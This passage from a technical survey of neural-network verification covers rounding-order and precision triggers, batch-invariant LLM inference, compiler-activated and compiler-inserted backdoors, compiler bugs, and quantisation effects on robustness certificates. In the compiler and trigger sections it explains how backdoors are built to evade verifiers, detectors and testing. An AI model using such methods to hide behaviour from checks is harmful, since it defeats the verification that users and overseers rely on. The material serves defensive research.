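Whether a verifier detects such a trigger can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. If it adds 1 to $2^{53}$ first and rounds outwards, it gets an interval from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+2$. Subtracting $2^{53}$ leaves [0, 2], so the verifier has to cover both behaviours. If it cancels the large numbers first, it gets [1, 1] and covers only one. For the precision trigger, a verifier that computes in double precision gets [1, 1] in any order, because $2^{24}+1$ needs no rounding at that precision. It therefore misses the other behaviour even if its interval arithmetic is correct.

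### Tests on ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues put triggers of this kind into an MNIST network. They ran it in PyTorch and in Flux, a machine-learning library for the Julia language, on CPUs and GPUs, with batch sizes of 1 and 10. Its accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the environment.

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, 0.11% accuracy is 11 correct answers, while random guessing would get about 1,000. The switch therefore turns nearly every right answer into a wrong one, rather than adding noise or breaking the network. It does this on unaltered images, so the certified class is already wrong at the centre of the certified ball. The earlier attacks needed a different input within the ball, often one extremely close to the decision boundary.

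They then tested ten configurations of existing verifiers on the networks, and all ten missed the precision trigger. All ten caught the easiest order trigger and missed the hardest one. Catching an easy order trigger is no evidence that a verifier accounts for the order in general, since its own calculation may have used an order that made the trigger visible.

A buyer could detect this kind of trigger without a verifier. When the altered behaviour is active, the network gets only about one in 900 randomly chosen test images right, so running a few labelled images on the production system would reveal it. The test has to use the production environment because testing images one at a time doesn't show how the network behaves on a server that processes them in batches of ten. Accuracy tests would also miss a trigger that requires both a specific environment and a specific input pattern.

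### A trigger that never fired

The hardest order trigger did not fire in any environment that Szász and colleagues tested. PyTorch and Flux evidently never used the order it was built to detect, on either type of processor or at either batch size. One could object that counting this against the verifiers is unfair, because no user of those systems would have seen a wrong answer.

Under the definition of the deployed verification problem, whether a verifier is wrong to approve the network despite the trigger depends on $E$. If $E$ is one of the tested environments, the altered output has probability zero, so it isn't in the set $r$ and approving the network is correct. If $E$ is "single precision, any order of addition", the altered output is in the set, and approving the network is an error even if no current library uses the order that produces that output.

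The broader definition is reasonable for a network that will stay in use after its software is replaced. Developers of numerical libraries change the order of addition to make programs faster, and they don't promise to preserve the last digits of a sum. A supplier who knows which hardware a customer will buy next year could also prepare a trigger for it. But a verifier that allows for every conceivable order computes wider bounds, and it will reject networks that contain no trigger because of orders that no machine uses.

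A certificate should therefore state which environments it covers. If a verifier's developers claim that its certificates hold everywhere, it should have to find the hardest trigger, but not if they name a specific system whose order of operations they know. The main conclusion of Szász and colleagues doesn't depend on this trigger, because all ten configurations also missed the precision trigger, and switching from double to single precision is an ordinary engineering decision.

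### Verifiers that allow for an unknown order

Some verifiers are already meant to cover more than one order of operations. GPUPoly's developers claim that it covers every order, but Szász and colleagues dispute that ERAN, the package it belongs to, is sound when the order varies. The precision trigger can't settle this disagreement, because GPUPoly's analysis has to use the same precision as the network.

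Murray's certifier comes closest to practical soundness for a known number format, because its rounding allowance doesn't depend on the order of operations. Murray didn't test it on environment triggers. But the simplest order triggers rely on large numbers that cancel, as his modified networks do, so the allowance would probably exceed the margin and the certifier would not certify the network, which is the safe result.

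JET, the solver by Tsao and Talbot, rounds outward, which keeps its bounds valid for the theoretical model. By the argument above, outward rounding keeps them valid for the deployed model only if JET adds the terms in the same order as that model does.

### Why batch size changes the result

An operator can make the execution environment repeatable instead of making the verifier cover many environments. The best-documented attempts involve large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, so each step is a classification with its own margin.

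At temperature zero, a language model should in principle always produce the same text from the same prompt. Horace He tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. He gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same request 1,000 times, each time for 1,000 tokens of text about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

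The two continuations must have had almost equal scores, so a tiny numerical difference was enough to change which one won. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the versions can diverge after one such change. An image classifier makes only one decision per image, which gives it far fewer chances of a near tie. The experiment shows that ordinary rounding differences can change decisions even when nobody designed the network to magnify them, but it doesn't suggest that this happens often in image classifiers.

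Horace He attributes differences in a language model's output for the same input to changes in the number of requests that the server processes together. A common explanation is that a graphics processor adds partial results in whatever order its threads finish, but the routines that a language model normally uses to generate text avoid such additions. Repeating a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data also gave bit-for-bit identical results.

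A graphics processor has many cores that work in parallel. If a batch contains many inputs, the program can give each core complete sums. If it contains only a few, this would leave most cores idle, so the program splits each sum across cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition. For very small batches, the program may also choose different hardware instructions, which can add their terms in yet another order. A user's result then depends on how busy the server is.

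He demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's results differed by as much as 1,669.25. He chose the numbers to produce a large effect. In each sum, the absolute values of the products add up to about two billion, but positive and negative products cancel so that no result exceeds about 1.7 million. The difference is less than one part in a million of the two-billion total and about a tenth of a percent of the largest results. The triggers exploit the same cancellation between positive and negative products.

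### What repeatable execution costs

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, and it is batch-invariant if the result for one input doesn't depend on how many other inputs are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide up the work the same way for every batch size.

Attention is harder to keep consistent because it combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the sums grow longer as the text does. Programs often split a long sum into as many equal parts as will keep the processor busy, and that number can change with the load. With four parts, for example, 1,000 entries are split into groups of 250. Horace He instead fixed the size of the parts. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 entries always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

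With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library. In a test on one graphics processor with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improvement to the attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than usual. He had made little effort to optimise the code, so the figures don't show how small the slowdown could become.

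The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach that same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation, that different batch sizes change how the kernels split their sums.

Batch invariance removes only one source of variation. A different graphics processor or version of PyTorch may still give different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* presents evidence that batch size and the number and type of graphics processors all affect a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and sometimes a different answer. To keep a certificate valid,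 an operator would also have to keep the same hardware and software versions, and repeat the certification after every upgrade.

### What a verifier would have to know

For randomised smoothing, repeatability is enough, because the certifier only counts the base classifier's answers, and the result doesn't depend on how the machine adds numbers. Batch size matters because certification may process 100,000 noisy copies in large batches, while the deployed system uses a few hundred in small ones. A network with a batch-size trigger could therefore behave well during certification and badly in use. Batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and software would prevent this.

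A verifier based on interval bounds needs more information. A server can return the same result every time without anyone outside knowing which order of addition produced it. To apply the proposition of Szász and colleagues, the verifier would have to know:

- the number format of each operation, including the format in which the machine accumulates sums
- how each kernel divides its sums, and in what order it combines the parts
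- the order of addition inside the hardware's own matrix instructions
- which kernel the library selects for each layer, on that hardware and in that version

The file that describes a network doesn't specify the number formats or the order of operations used to run it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al.) makes this point about ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks between programs. It therefore analyses networks as C programs, which specify both.

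A simple example is the SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, which never decreases as $x$ grows in real arithmetic but can decrease in single precision. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore not hold for a program that computes it in single precision.

Existing tools can't do this for networks of a useful size. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples, from single activation functions to complete networks. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Many of the tools improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but progress was more modest after the larger version appeared in late 2025. An earlier study that they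 cite found that software verifiers couldn't prove two matrix multiplication methods equivalent for inputs larger than 10 by 10 by 10.

Source code does not fully determine a network's output either. The C standard library's mathematical functions can return slightly different values on different systems, so Manino and colleagues supplied explicit versions of them in a separate experiment, with little effect on the results. The compiler must also preserve the arithmetic that the verifier examined, unless the analysis covers the compiled program.

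## Compilers that change a model's decisions

Before most products run a network, a deep-learning compiler turns it into a faster program for a particular chip, usually changing the arithmetic. The difference from the certified network is normally too small to notice. But *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents networks built to behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes them, and then to respond to a hidden trigger.

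### From network to machine code

The compiler's front end turns the network into a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, and simplifies it. One important simplification is fusion, which merges neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't have to send intermediate results to main memory and back. The back end turns each remaining node into code and decides how to divide loops and sums among the chip's parallel units.

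Chen and colleagues illustrate fusion with a tiny model that they compiled with TVM, an open-source compiler:

$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}}\;\longrightarrow\;0.1x+0.2 .$$

TVM calculates the constants in advance and merges the two operations into one. In real arithmetic, the original and compiled models give the same result. On the computer with three significant decimal digits, their results differ for $x=97.7$. The original model adds 0.3 to 9.77, rounds 10.07 to 10.1, subtracts 0.1 and returns 10.0. The compiled model adds 0.2 to 9.77 and returns 9.97, which is the exact answer.

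The compiler made this result more accurate, but it also replaced the constants that a verifier would have examined. Murray's rounding allowance holds for any order of addition but is calculated for a particular set of weights, so an engineer would have to run the certifier on the simplified graph.

### Same scores or same decisions

Let $M(x)$ be the scores of the original model and $C(x)$ those of the compiled one. Chen and colleagues define three grades of equivalence:

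- **Semantic equivalence:** $M(x)=C(x)$ for every input.
- **Decision equivalence:** $\arg\max M(x)=\arg\max C(x)$ for every input.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** the decisions agree on every input in a finite test set.

A robustness certificate carries over to the compiled model if that model makes the same decision as the original on every input in the certified ball. Testing can only show that the two models agree on the inputs tested.

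Chen and colleagues compared three image networks before and after compilation with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and a GPU. They tested each of the 18 combinations on 100 random test images. The compiled networks' scores always differed slightly from the originals', with the largest deviations between about $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$, so none of the compilers produced an exactly equivalent network. However, the decisions matched on all 100 images in every combination.

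However, 100 images are too few to show that the decisions always agree. In a later experiment on full test sets of 10,000 images, decision equivalence failed for some ordinary networks, although very rarely. The lowest agreement rate was 99.94%, or about six changed decisions. At that rate, a sample of 100 images would reveal a disagreement only about 6% of the time.

A bound on the deviation would be more useful than a count of agreements. If compilation never changed a score by more than $d$, it could change a margin by at most $2d$, and every certificate with more than $2d$ of margin to spare would still hold. But the largest deviation on 100 images doesn't bound the deviation on other inputs, and the weights can be chosen to make the deviation on those inputs much larger.

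### A threshold between two roundings

In the three-digit example, suppose a later neuron subtracts the model's result from 9.98 and applies ReLU. The original model's 10.0 gives −0.02, which ReLU replaces with 0. The compiled model's 9.97 gives 0.01, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Later layers can amplify this difference enough to change the decision.

Chen and colleagues use this principle to build a backdoor. They place the threshold so that the compiled model's response to a trigger falls on one side, while the original model's response to the trigger and both models' responses without it fall on the other. The attacker publishes the network on a public site. A customer downloads it, tests it and compiles it with ordinary software. The attacker does not alter the compiler, but has to know or guess which one the customer will use.

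The researchers tested six image networks with the same three compilers, again on a CPU and a GPU. The trigger was a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in a corner of the image. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's chosen class about as often as random guessing. After compilation, it did so on 96.6% to 100% of images, and on 100% in most combinations. On images without the patch, the compiled and uncompiled networks agreed at least 99.91% of the time, so a customer who compared them on ordinary test images would see almost no difference.

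Four backdoor detectors also found nothing suspicious. They scanned the networks before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, so this result doesn't show that they would miss an active backdoor. Scanning the compiled program is harder because it usually lacks the functions for computing gradients that many analysis methods need.

As with the environment triggers by Szász and colleagues, testing the compiled model helps only if the test uses the production setup. In one network prepared specifically for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, the trigger worked on 99.79% of images in that setup but only about 10.8% in each of the five others, which is close to chance for ten classes.

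Training the downloaded network a little more before compiling it weakens the backdoor. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared with about 10% for a clean network. The extra training requires computing time and labelled data. It also changes the weights, so any earlier certificate would no longer apply.

The experiments show that a customer can't assume that evidence about the original network also holds for the compiled one. They don't refute certificates at typical radii, because the patch can change 192 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, probably by far more than such a radius allows.

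### Triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers in models that nobody had altered to contain them. They compiled the 100 most downloaded image models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, using PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. For each model, they started from ordinary photographs and used gradients to find an input whose two highest scores were almost equal. If compilation changed the decision on that input, they replaced its least important pixels with random values, continuing as long as compilation still changed the decision on at least 80% of the randomised versions. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found one for 31 of the 100 models.

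"Natural" describes the models, not the inputs. The search deliberately brought each input close to a tie between two classes, which is rare for ordinary photographs. The triggers were also large. In one example, the search could replace 25,373 pixels, so an attacker would have to control about half of a standard 224-by-224 image. Someone with that much control could usually cause a wrong answer with an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker also can't choose an arbitrary class, because compilation only changes which of two nearly tied classes scores higher.

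Jia and Rinard's continuity argument implies that the models have such near-ties. The 80% figure is more surprising, because random values in half of an image should normally change the scores by much more than a rounding error. An independent replication would be valuable. For now, the search is good evidence that compilation can change the decisions of popular models, but weak evidence of a practical attack on them.

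### When the compiler is malicious

The attack by Chen and colleagues is hidden in the model's weights and relies on a compiler that has not been tampered with. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse case, in which the compiler adds a backdoor to a clean network. This could happen if a customer downloads a model that somebody else has compiled, installs a compiler without checking its source code, or uses a compiler to which someone has contributed malicious code.

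In one attack, a modified version of the TVM compiler adds a small detector to the network's graph. If the detector finds a secret trigger pattern in the input, the compiled program returns the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it returns the network's own answer. The trigger worked every time, and the backdoor had no effect on inputs without the trigger.

For images, the pattern occupies an area of 10 by 10 pixels with little contrast. The attacker sets its colours to the area's average and shifts some of the 300 values by one brightness step. In an area of uniform colour, the L2 norm of this change is at most

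$$\frac{\sqrt{300}}{255}\approx0.068 .$$

This is less than half of 0.14, the radius at which Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy. A malicious compiler could therefore make a correct certificate fail well inside its radius, although Clifford and colleagues didn't test certified networks. The proof would still be true of the weights, which the compiler doesn't change.

Testing is very unlikely to find the pattern by chance, since it involves 300 yes-or-no choices. Metamorphic testing changes a network in ways that shouldn't affect its answers and checks that the compiled versions agree. It doesn't help either, because all the versions contain the same detector. In a compiled language model that the researchers examined, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They think the backdoor can be found with prior knowledge of the attack, but not in general.

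Adding random noise to the input can destroy this version of the pattern. Randomised smoothing is in principle a stronger defence, because its theorem covers any base classifier, including one with a backdoor. For this defence to work, the certifier has to run the compiled base classifier, and the program that adds the noise and counts the votes has to come from elsewhere. If the malicious compiler also processes that program, it can add the backdoor around the whole procedure. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need provenance, meaning evidence of where each part came from and how it was made, for the compiler as well as the data and the model. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

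### Compiler bugs without an attacker

An ordinary compiler bug has already affected a widely used AI service. In August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code for selecting the next token in its Claude language models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this code triggered a miscompilation by XLA, Google's compiler, on Google's TPU chips. The bug affected an operation that approximately finds the highest-scoring candidate tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug had been latent and that it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

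In *XLA from the Trenches*, Google engineers Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report more than 142 resolved bugs in the TPU compiler and another 103 findings under review. Most of the resolved bugs produced wrong numbers without any error message. In one, writing a value to position 5 of a 300-entry list also overwrote position 261, because the compiler numbered positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values. Another made a customer's search system lose about 30% of its top-ranked results.

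In another case, the compiler kept too much precision. The program was meant to measure rounding error by rounding each number to 16 bits and subtracting the result from the original. The compiler left the numbers in 32-bit registers and skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the fused operation to inspect it, the bug disappeared, because the separate parts stored their intermediate results in 16 bits.

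### Testing and translation validation

Cano and colleagues compare the output of compiled operations with that of the compiler's default settings, an unfused version or a slower reference program. They take many of these operations from Google's real workloads and use AI agents to write more tests and draft repairs for people to review. The compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but these cover only a small part of the possible combinations of operations, sizes and settings.

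The comparison has to allow for harmless rounding. Cano and colleagues say engineers start to ignore the reports if even 5% are false alarms. But the backdoor by Chen and colleagues starts from a difference that any reasonable tolerance would accept. The final decision changes dramatically only when the input contains the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. A verified compiler, for example, comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) names CompCert as the first realistic verified compiler for C and notes that CompCert's proof includes floating-point arithmetic. A verified compiler takes effort to prove correct and requires a separate set of tools.

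In translation validation, a separate program tries to prove after each compilation that the output has the same meaning as the input, so the compiler itself doesn't have to be proved correct. MLIR-TV does this for MLIR, a framework that many deep-learning compilers use. To finish in a reasonable time, it over-approximates floating-point arithmetic, allowing more results than a machine can produce, so it may fail to confirm a correct compilation. Chen and colleagues add that it supports only a limited set of compiler steps and mainly looks for logical errors. A rounding difference from fusion is usually not a logical error. If the validator requires identical bits, it will reject most useful optimisations, but if it accepts every change that is correct in real arithmetic, it will also accept the fusion that the backdoor needs.

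### Bounding how often decisions differ

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, ask an easier question: how often do the original and compiled models disagree on random inputs? For a chosen distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs, the quantity of interest is

$$p=\Pr_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\!\left[\arg\max C(x')\ne\arg\max M(x')\right].$$

The user sets a tolerated rate $\theta$, a separation $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. ProCerDCL returns YES if the evidence shows $p\le\theta$, NO if it shows $p>\theta+\eta$, and NONE if it shows neither. It returns YES with probability at most $\delta$ when $p>\theta$, and NO with probability at most $\delta$ when $p\le\theta+\eta$.

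The program draws random inputs, runs both models on each and counts disagreements, updating an upper and a lower bound on $p$ as it goes. It returns YES once the upper bound is at most $\theta$, NO once the lower bound exceeds $\theta+\eta$, and NONE if it reaches a preset number of draws without an answer. Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow for a test that stops at the first favourable moment, so ProCerDCL uses wider bounds that remain valid however often it checks them.

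The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The draws must be independent and come from the stated distribution. The tester must be able to run both models, but doesn't need their weights or the compiler's source code. The result for each input must be fixed and must not depend on earlier inputs or the rest of the batch.

Li and colleagues checked the last assumption by repeating and rearranging batches of 256 inputs, and no decisions changed. Running the same inputs one at a time changed 4 of 25,088 decisions on one network and 1 of 25,600 on another, both compiled with NVIDIA's TensorRT. A verdict therefore applies only to the batch size used in the test.

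The main experiment used 20 inputs from each of 21 tasks and compiled the networks with TensorRT and with TorchInductor, the code-generating part of PyTorch's compiler. For each of these 840 combinations, ProCerDCL sampled uniformly from an L2 ball around the input. The radius was set so that about 1% of random changes would move the compiled model away from the original model's answer at the centre. With $\theta=10^{-3}$, ProCerDCL returned 817 YES, 19 NONE and 4 NO verdicts, after a median of 13,312 draws. Lower rates take many more draws to confirm. With $\theta=10^{-4}$, it confirmed only 1 of 50 inputs on one CIFAR-10 network, after an average of about two million draws per input. At half the radius, it confirmed all 50.

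To see what the method can detect, the researchers changed the weights of one layer in the compiled version of that network, imitating a compiler that slightly miscalculates a constant. The table includes only disagreements in which the original model gives the same answer as it does at the centre of the ball.

| Relative size of the fault | Changed decisions, of 1,000 test images | Disagreement rate in the balls | Verdicts on 30 inputs at $\theta=10^{-3}$ |
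|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.025% | 30 YES |
| 2% | 0 | 0.038% | 26 YES, 4 NONE |
| 20% | 1 | 0.21% | 9 YES, 5 NONE, 16 NO |
| 120% | 18 | 3.8% | 7 YES, 23 NO |

Sampling around the inputs reveals the 20% fault much more clearly than the test images do. But none of the inputs get a NO verdict with the 2% fault, and seven get a YES even with the largest fault. Each verdict applies only to the neighbourhood of one input, so the tester has to choose neighbourhoods that the fault affects.

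The results on two real bugs in Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to TensorRT, were similar. One bug made the compiled program interpolate pixels with the wrong method. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty program on all 30 inputs, after about 1,000 draws each, and accepted the repaired version on all 30. Ordinary testing would also have found this bug, since it changed 52 of 10,000 test decisions. The other bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 decisions, but ProCerDCL still returned YES on 3 of 30 inputs and NONE on 6.

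Li and colleagues compared the newer method with an older one, PROVERO, on the robustness of a single model. PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples, even though its guarantee is weaker. The number of samples matters because engineers would have to repeat the check after every new compilation.

### Random changes and chosen changes

A YES from ProCerDCL is much weaker than a robustness certificate at the same radius. It allows disagreements that are rare under random sampling, but an attacker can search for those rare inputs and use only those.

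The difference is especially large when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the original and compiled versions of a CIFAR-10 network disagree everywhere beyond a flat boundary that lies a tenth of the ball's radius from the input. An attacker who knows the direction can cross the boundary by moving just over a tenth of the radius. But because the inputs have 3,072 coordinates, a random point in the ball is usually displaced by less than 2% of the radius in any one direction, and the chance that it lies beyond the boundary is about one in 70 million. ProCerDCL would almost certainly return YES at $\theta=10^{-3}$. It would also accept compiled models with the backdoors above, because random changes almost never produce the secret pattern.

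Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but its guarantee covers every change within the radius because a small change to the input can't abruptly change the share of votes for a class. ProCerDCL doesn't alter the compiled model, whose decision can change abruptly.

The two methods could work together. Suppose the original base classifier returns the top class with probability at least $p_0$ under Gaussian noise, and ProCerDCL shows that the compiled version disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\theta$ of the same noisy inputs. The compiled version then returns that class with probability at least $p_0-\theta$, so the smoothed compiled classifier has a certified radius of

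$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0-\theta),$$

provided that $p_0-\theta$ is above one half. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_0=0.99$ and $\theta=0.001$, the radius falls only from 1.163 to 1.145. The error probabilities of the two procedures add up, and the deployed system has to use the smoothed classifier. Li and colleagues didn't test Gaussian noise, but their method accepts any fixed distribution that a program can sample.

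## Quantised models that lose the properties of the original

Compilers are designed to keep a network's scores the same apart from tiny rounding differences, but engineers who quantise a network intentionally allow much larger ones. Quantisation stores the network's numbers in 8 bits or fewer instead of 32, which saves memory and energy and lets the network run on chips that only do integer arithmetic. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, storing them in 8 bits can change a weight of 0.21 by almost 2%, whereas one rounding in single precision changes it by at most 0.000006%.

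### Scale, rounding and saturation

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula. Quantisation replaces a number $v$ with the integer

$$q=\operatorname{clamp}\big(\operatorname{round}(v/s)+z;\ q_{\min},\,q_{\max}\big),$$

and $q$ then stands for the value $s(q-z)$. The scale $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values. The zero point $z$ is the integer that stands for 0, and clamping replaces anything outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range.

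With 8 bits, $q$ ranges from −128 to 127. If $s=1/32$ and $z=0$, a weight of 0.21 becomes 7, which stands for 0.21875. A value of 5 would need the integer 160, so it saturates at 127, which stands for about 3.97. Rounding causes an error of at most $s/2$, but the error from saturation has no such limit. With a fixed number of bits, a smaller scale reduces the rounding error but makes saturation more likely.

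Engineers can quantise only the weights or also the activations, which are the values that pass between layers. They can quantise after training, or include the rounding in training so that the network adapts to it. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) treats the real-valued, single-precision and integer versions as different interpretations of the same parameters. A certificate for one version doesn't automatically hold for another.

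### Finer rounding can give a worse answer

Using more bits in a quantised network does not always make it behave more like the original. A linear classifier with weights (0.21, 0.21, −0.41) and no bias shows why. It picks the class from the sign of its score. The table gives the score for the input (1, 1, 1) and the input's L2 distance to the decision boundary.

| Weights rounded to multiples of | Rounded weights | Score | Distance to boundary |
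|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.21, 0.21, −0.41 | +0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1/8 | 0.25, 0.25, −0.375 | +0.125 | 0.243 |
| 1/16 | 0.1875, 0.1875, −0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.122 |
| 1/32 | 0.21875, 0.21875, −0.40625 | +0.03125 | 0.061 |

Reducing the rounding step from 1/8 to 1/16 makes every weight more accurate but changes the predicted class, because all three rounding errors push the score up at 1/8 and down at 1/16. The 1/16 version has a larger certified radius than the original model, but for the other class.

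More bits reduce the largest possible error. Each of the three weights can be wrong by up to half a step, so the score can be wrong by at most 1.5 steps. The score is guaranteed to have the right sign once the step is 1/256 or smaller. With larger steps, the sign depends on which way the individual errors go.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, show that robustness can also be both gained and lost as the number of bits increases. Their example network has one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. For the input 3/2 and all changes of up to 1, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For the input 9/2 and all changes of up to 2, it is robust only with two. One fractional bit is enough to store all the weights exactly, so the differences come from rounding the activations.

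They also trained an MNIST network with 890 neurons, counting the 784 inputs, and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. For each test image, they compared the verdict of Reluplex, a verifier that assumes real arithmetic, with an exact verdict on the quantised network. The L-infinity radius was one or two brightness steps. These are the results for the 244 images on which every check finished:

| Bits | Accuracy without attack | Original robust, quantised not | Quantised robust, original not |
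|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 25% at 6 bits overstates the problem for certificates. Only 3.7% of the images were both correctly classified and vulnerable at 6 bits, so most of the 25% must be images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any attack, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. At 10 bits, accuracy is slightly higher than the original's 94.7%, yet one of 244 images still loses its robustness. One image is too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that the original proof doesn't carry over. Some images were also robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

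Other work suggests that quantisation can help against attackers. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a study in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones. The study used existing attacks and did not look for weaknesses specific to the hardware. Part of the apparent gain may arise because attacks miss more of the vulnerable inputs when networks are coarsely quantised. In the MNIST experiment, a gradient attack found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about 10% of them at 7 bits.

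### Proving properties of the integer network

To avoid these errors, Giacobbe and colleagues verify the quantised network itself. Its neurons compute

$$\bar x_i=\operatorname{clamp}\Big(\bar b_i+\operatorname{int}\big(2^{-F}\textstyle\sum_j \bar w_{ij}\,\bar x_j\big);\ 0,\ 2^F N\Big),$$

where the bars mark integers, $F$ is the number of fractional bits, $N$ is the highest activation allowed, and $\operatorname{int}$ drops the fractional part. An SMT solver for bit vectors represents each integer as a string of bits and translates these operations into logical constraints. It then searches the ball for a counterexample, as other complete verifiers do.

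Unlike floating-point sums, integer sums are exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The product of two 8-bit integers fits into 16 bits, and adding 784 such products needs at most 10 more, so a 32-bit register is large enough. A proof can then describe the machine's arithmetic exactly, whatever the batch size or the number of threads. By contrast, Murray's certifier approves nothing in half-precision floating point, because it has to allow for a rounding error in every addition.

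Giacobbe and colleagues sped up verification by changing the order of the additions, which doesn't affect the result. The chip adds the products one after another, but they gave the solver a balanced tree of sums. At 6 bits, this cut the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. At 7 or more bits, the solver never finished within 16 hours on the original chain of sums. With the tree, the median time rose from about 1.5 hours at 7 bits to 9 hours at 10 bits.

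I find the argument for integers convincing, but it holds only under three conditions. First, the proof must use the chip's rounding rule. Giacobbe and colleagues describe $\operatorname{int}$ as rounding towards zero but encode it as a right shift of the bits, which rounds down, so −3/2 becomes −2 instead of −1. Second, sums must not saturate before they are complete. On a chip that limits every intermediate result to 127, $(100+100)-100$ gives 27, while $100+(100-100)$ gives 100. Third, all the arithmetic must use integers. Many quantised language models store only their weights as integers and convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so their results can still depend on the order of addition.

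### Is the integer problem harder?

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. The result gave the impression that quantisation makes verification fundamentally harder.

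*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows, however, that if the network is already in a fixed number format, verification is NP-complete, just as it is in exact arithmetic. A counterexample is a short list of integers that anyone can check by running the network. The PSPACE result also requires the bit width to be a separate input to the problem. Writing down a width of one million takes only seven digits, but a single number of that width takes a million bits. A network with a given 8-bit format doesn't have this problem.

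Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with existing solvers. Running times may still differ greatly in practice, as they can between two NP-complete problems. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are on in a real-valued network, it only has to solve a linear program, which is fast. In a quantised network, it still has to search over integers because every neuron rounds.

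In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits they proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but at 7 bits every check timed out. The method in the 2020 technical report made this kind of verification several orders of magnitude faster, but in 2026 Debbas and colleagues still describe exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. They tested their own faster, approximate method on networks with 300 hidden neurons. A verifier working in real arithmetic handled a network with 138 million parameters in the same year's competition, though only for some very restricted changes to the input.

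### Carrying a guarantee over to the quantised network

An engineer can bound how far the quantised network's scores differ from the original's, rather than verify the quantised network from scratch. As with compilation, the original's certificates then still hold if their margins are large enough.

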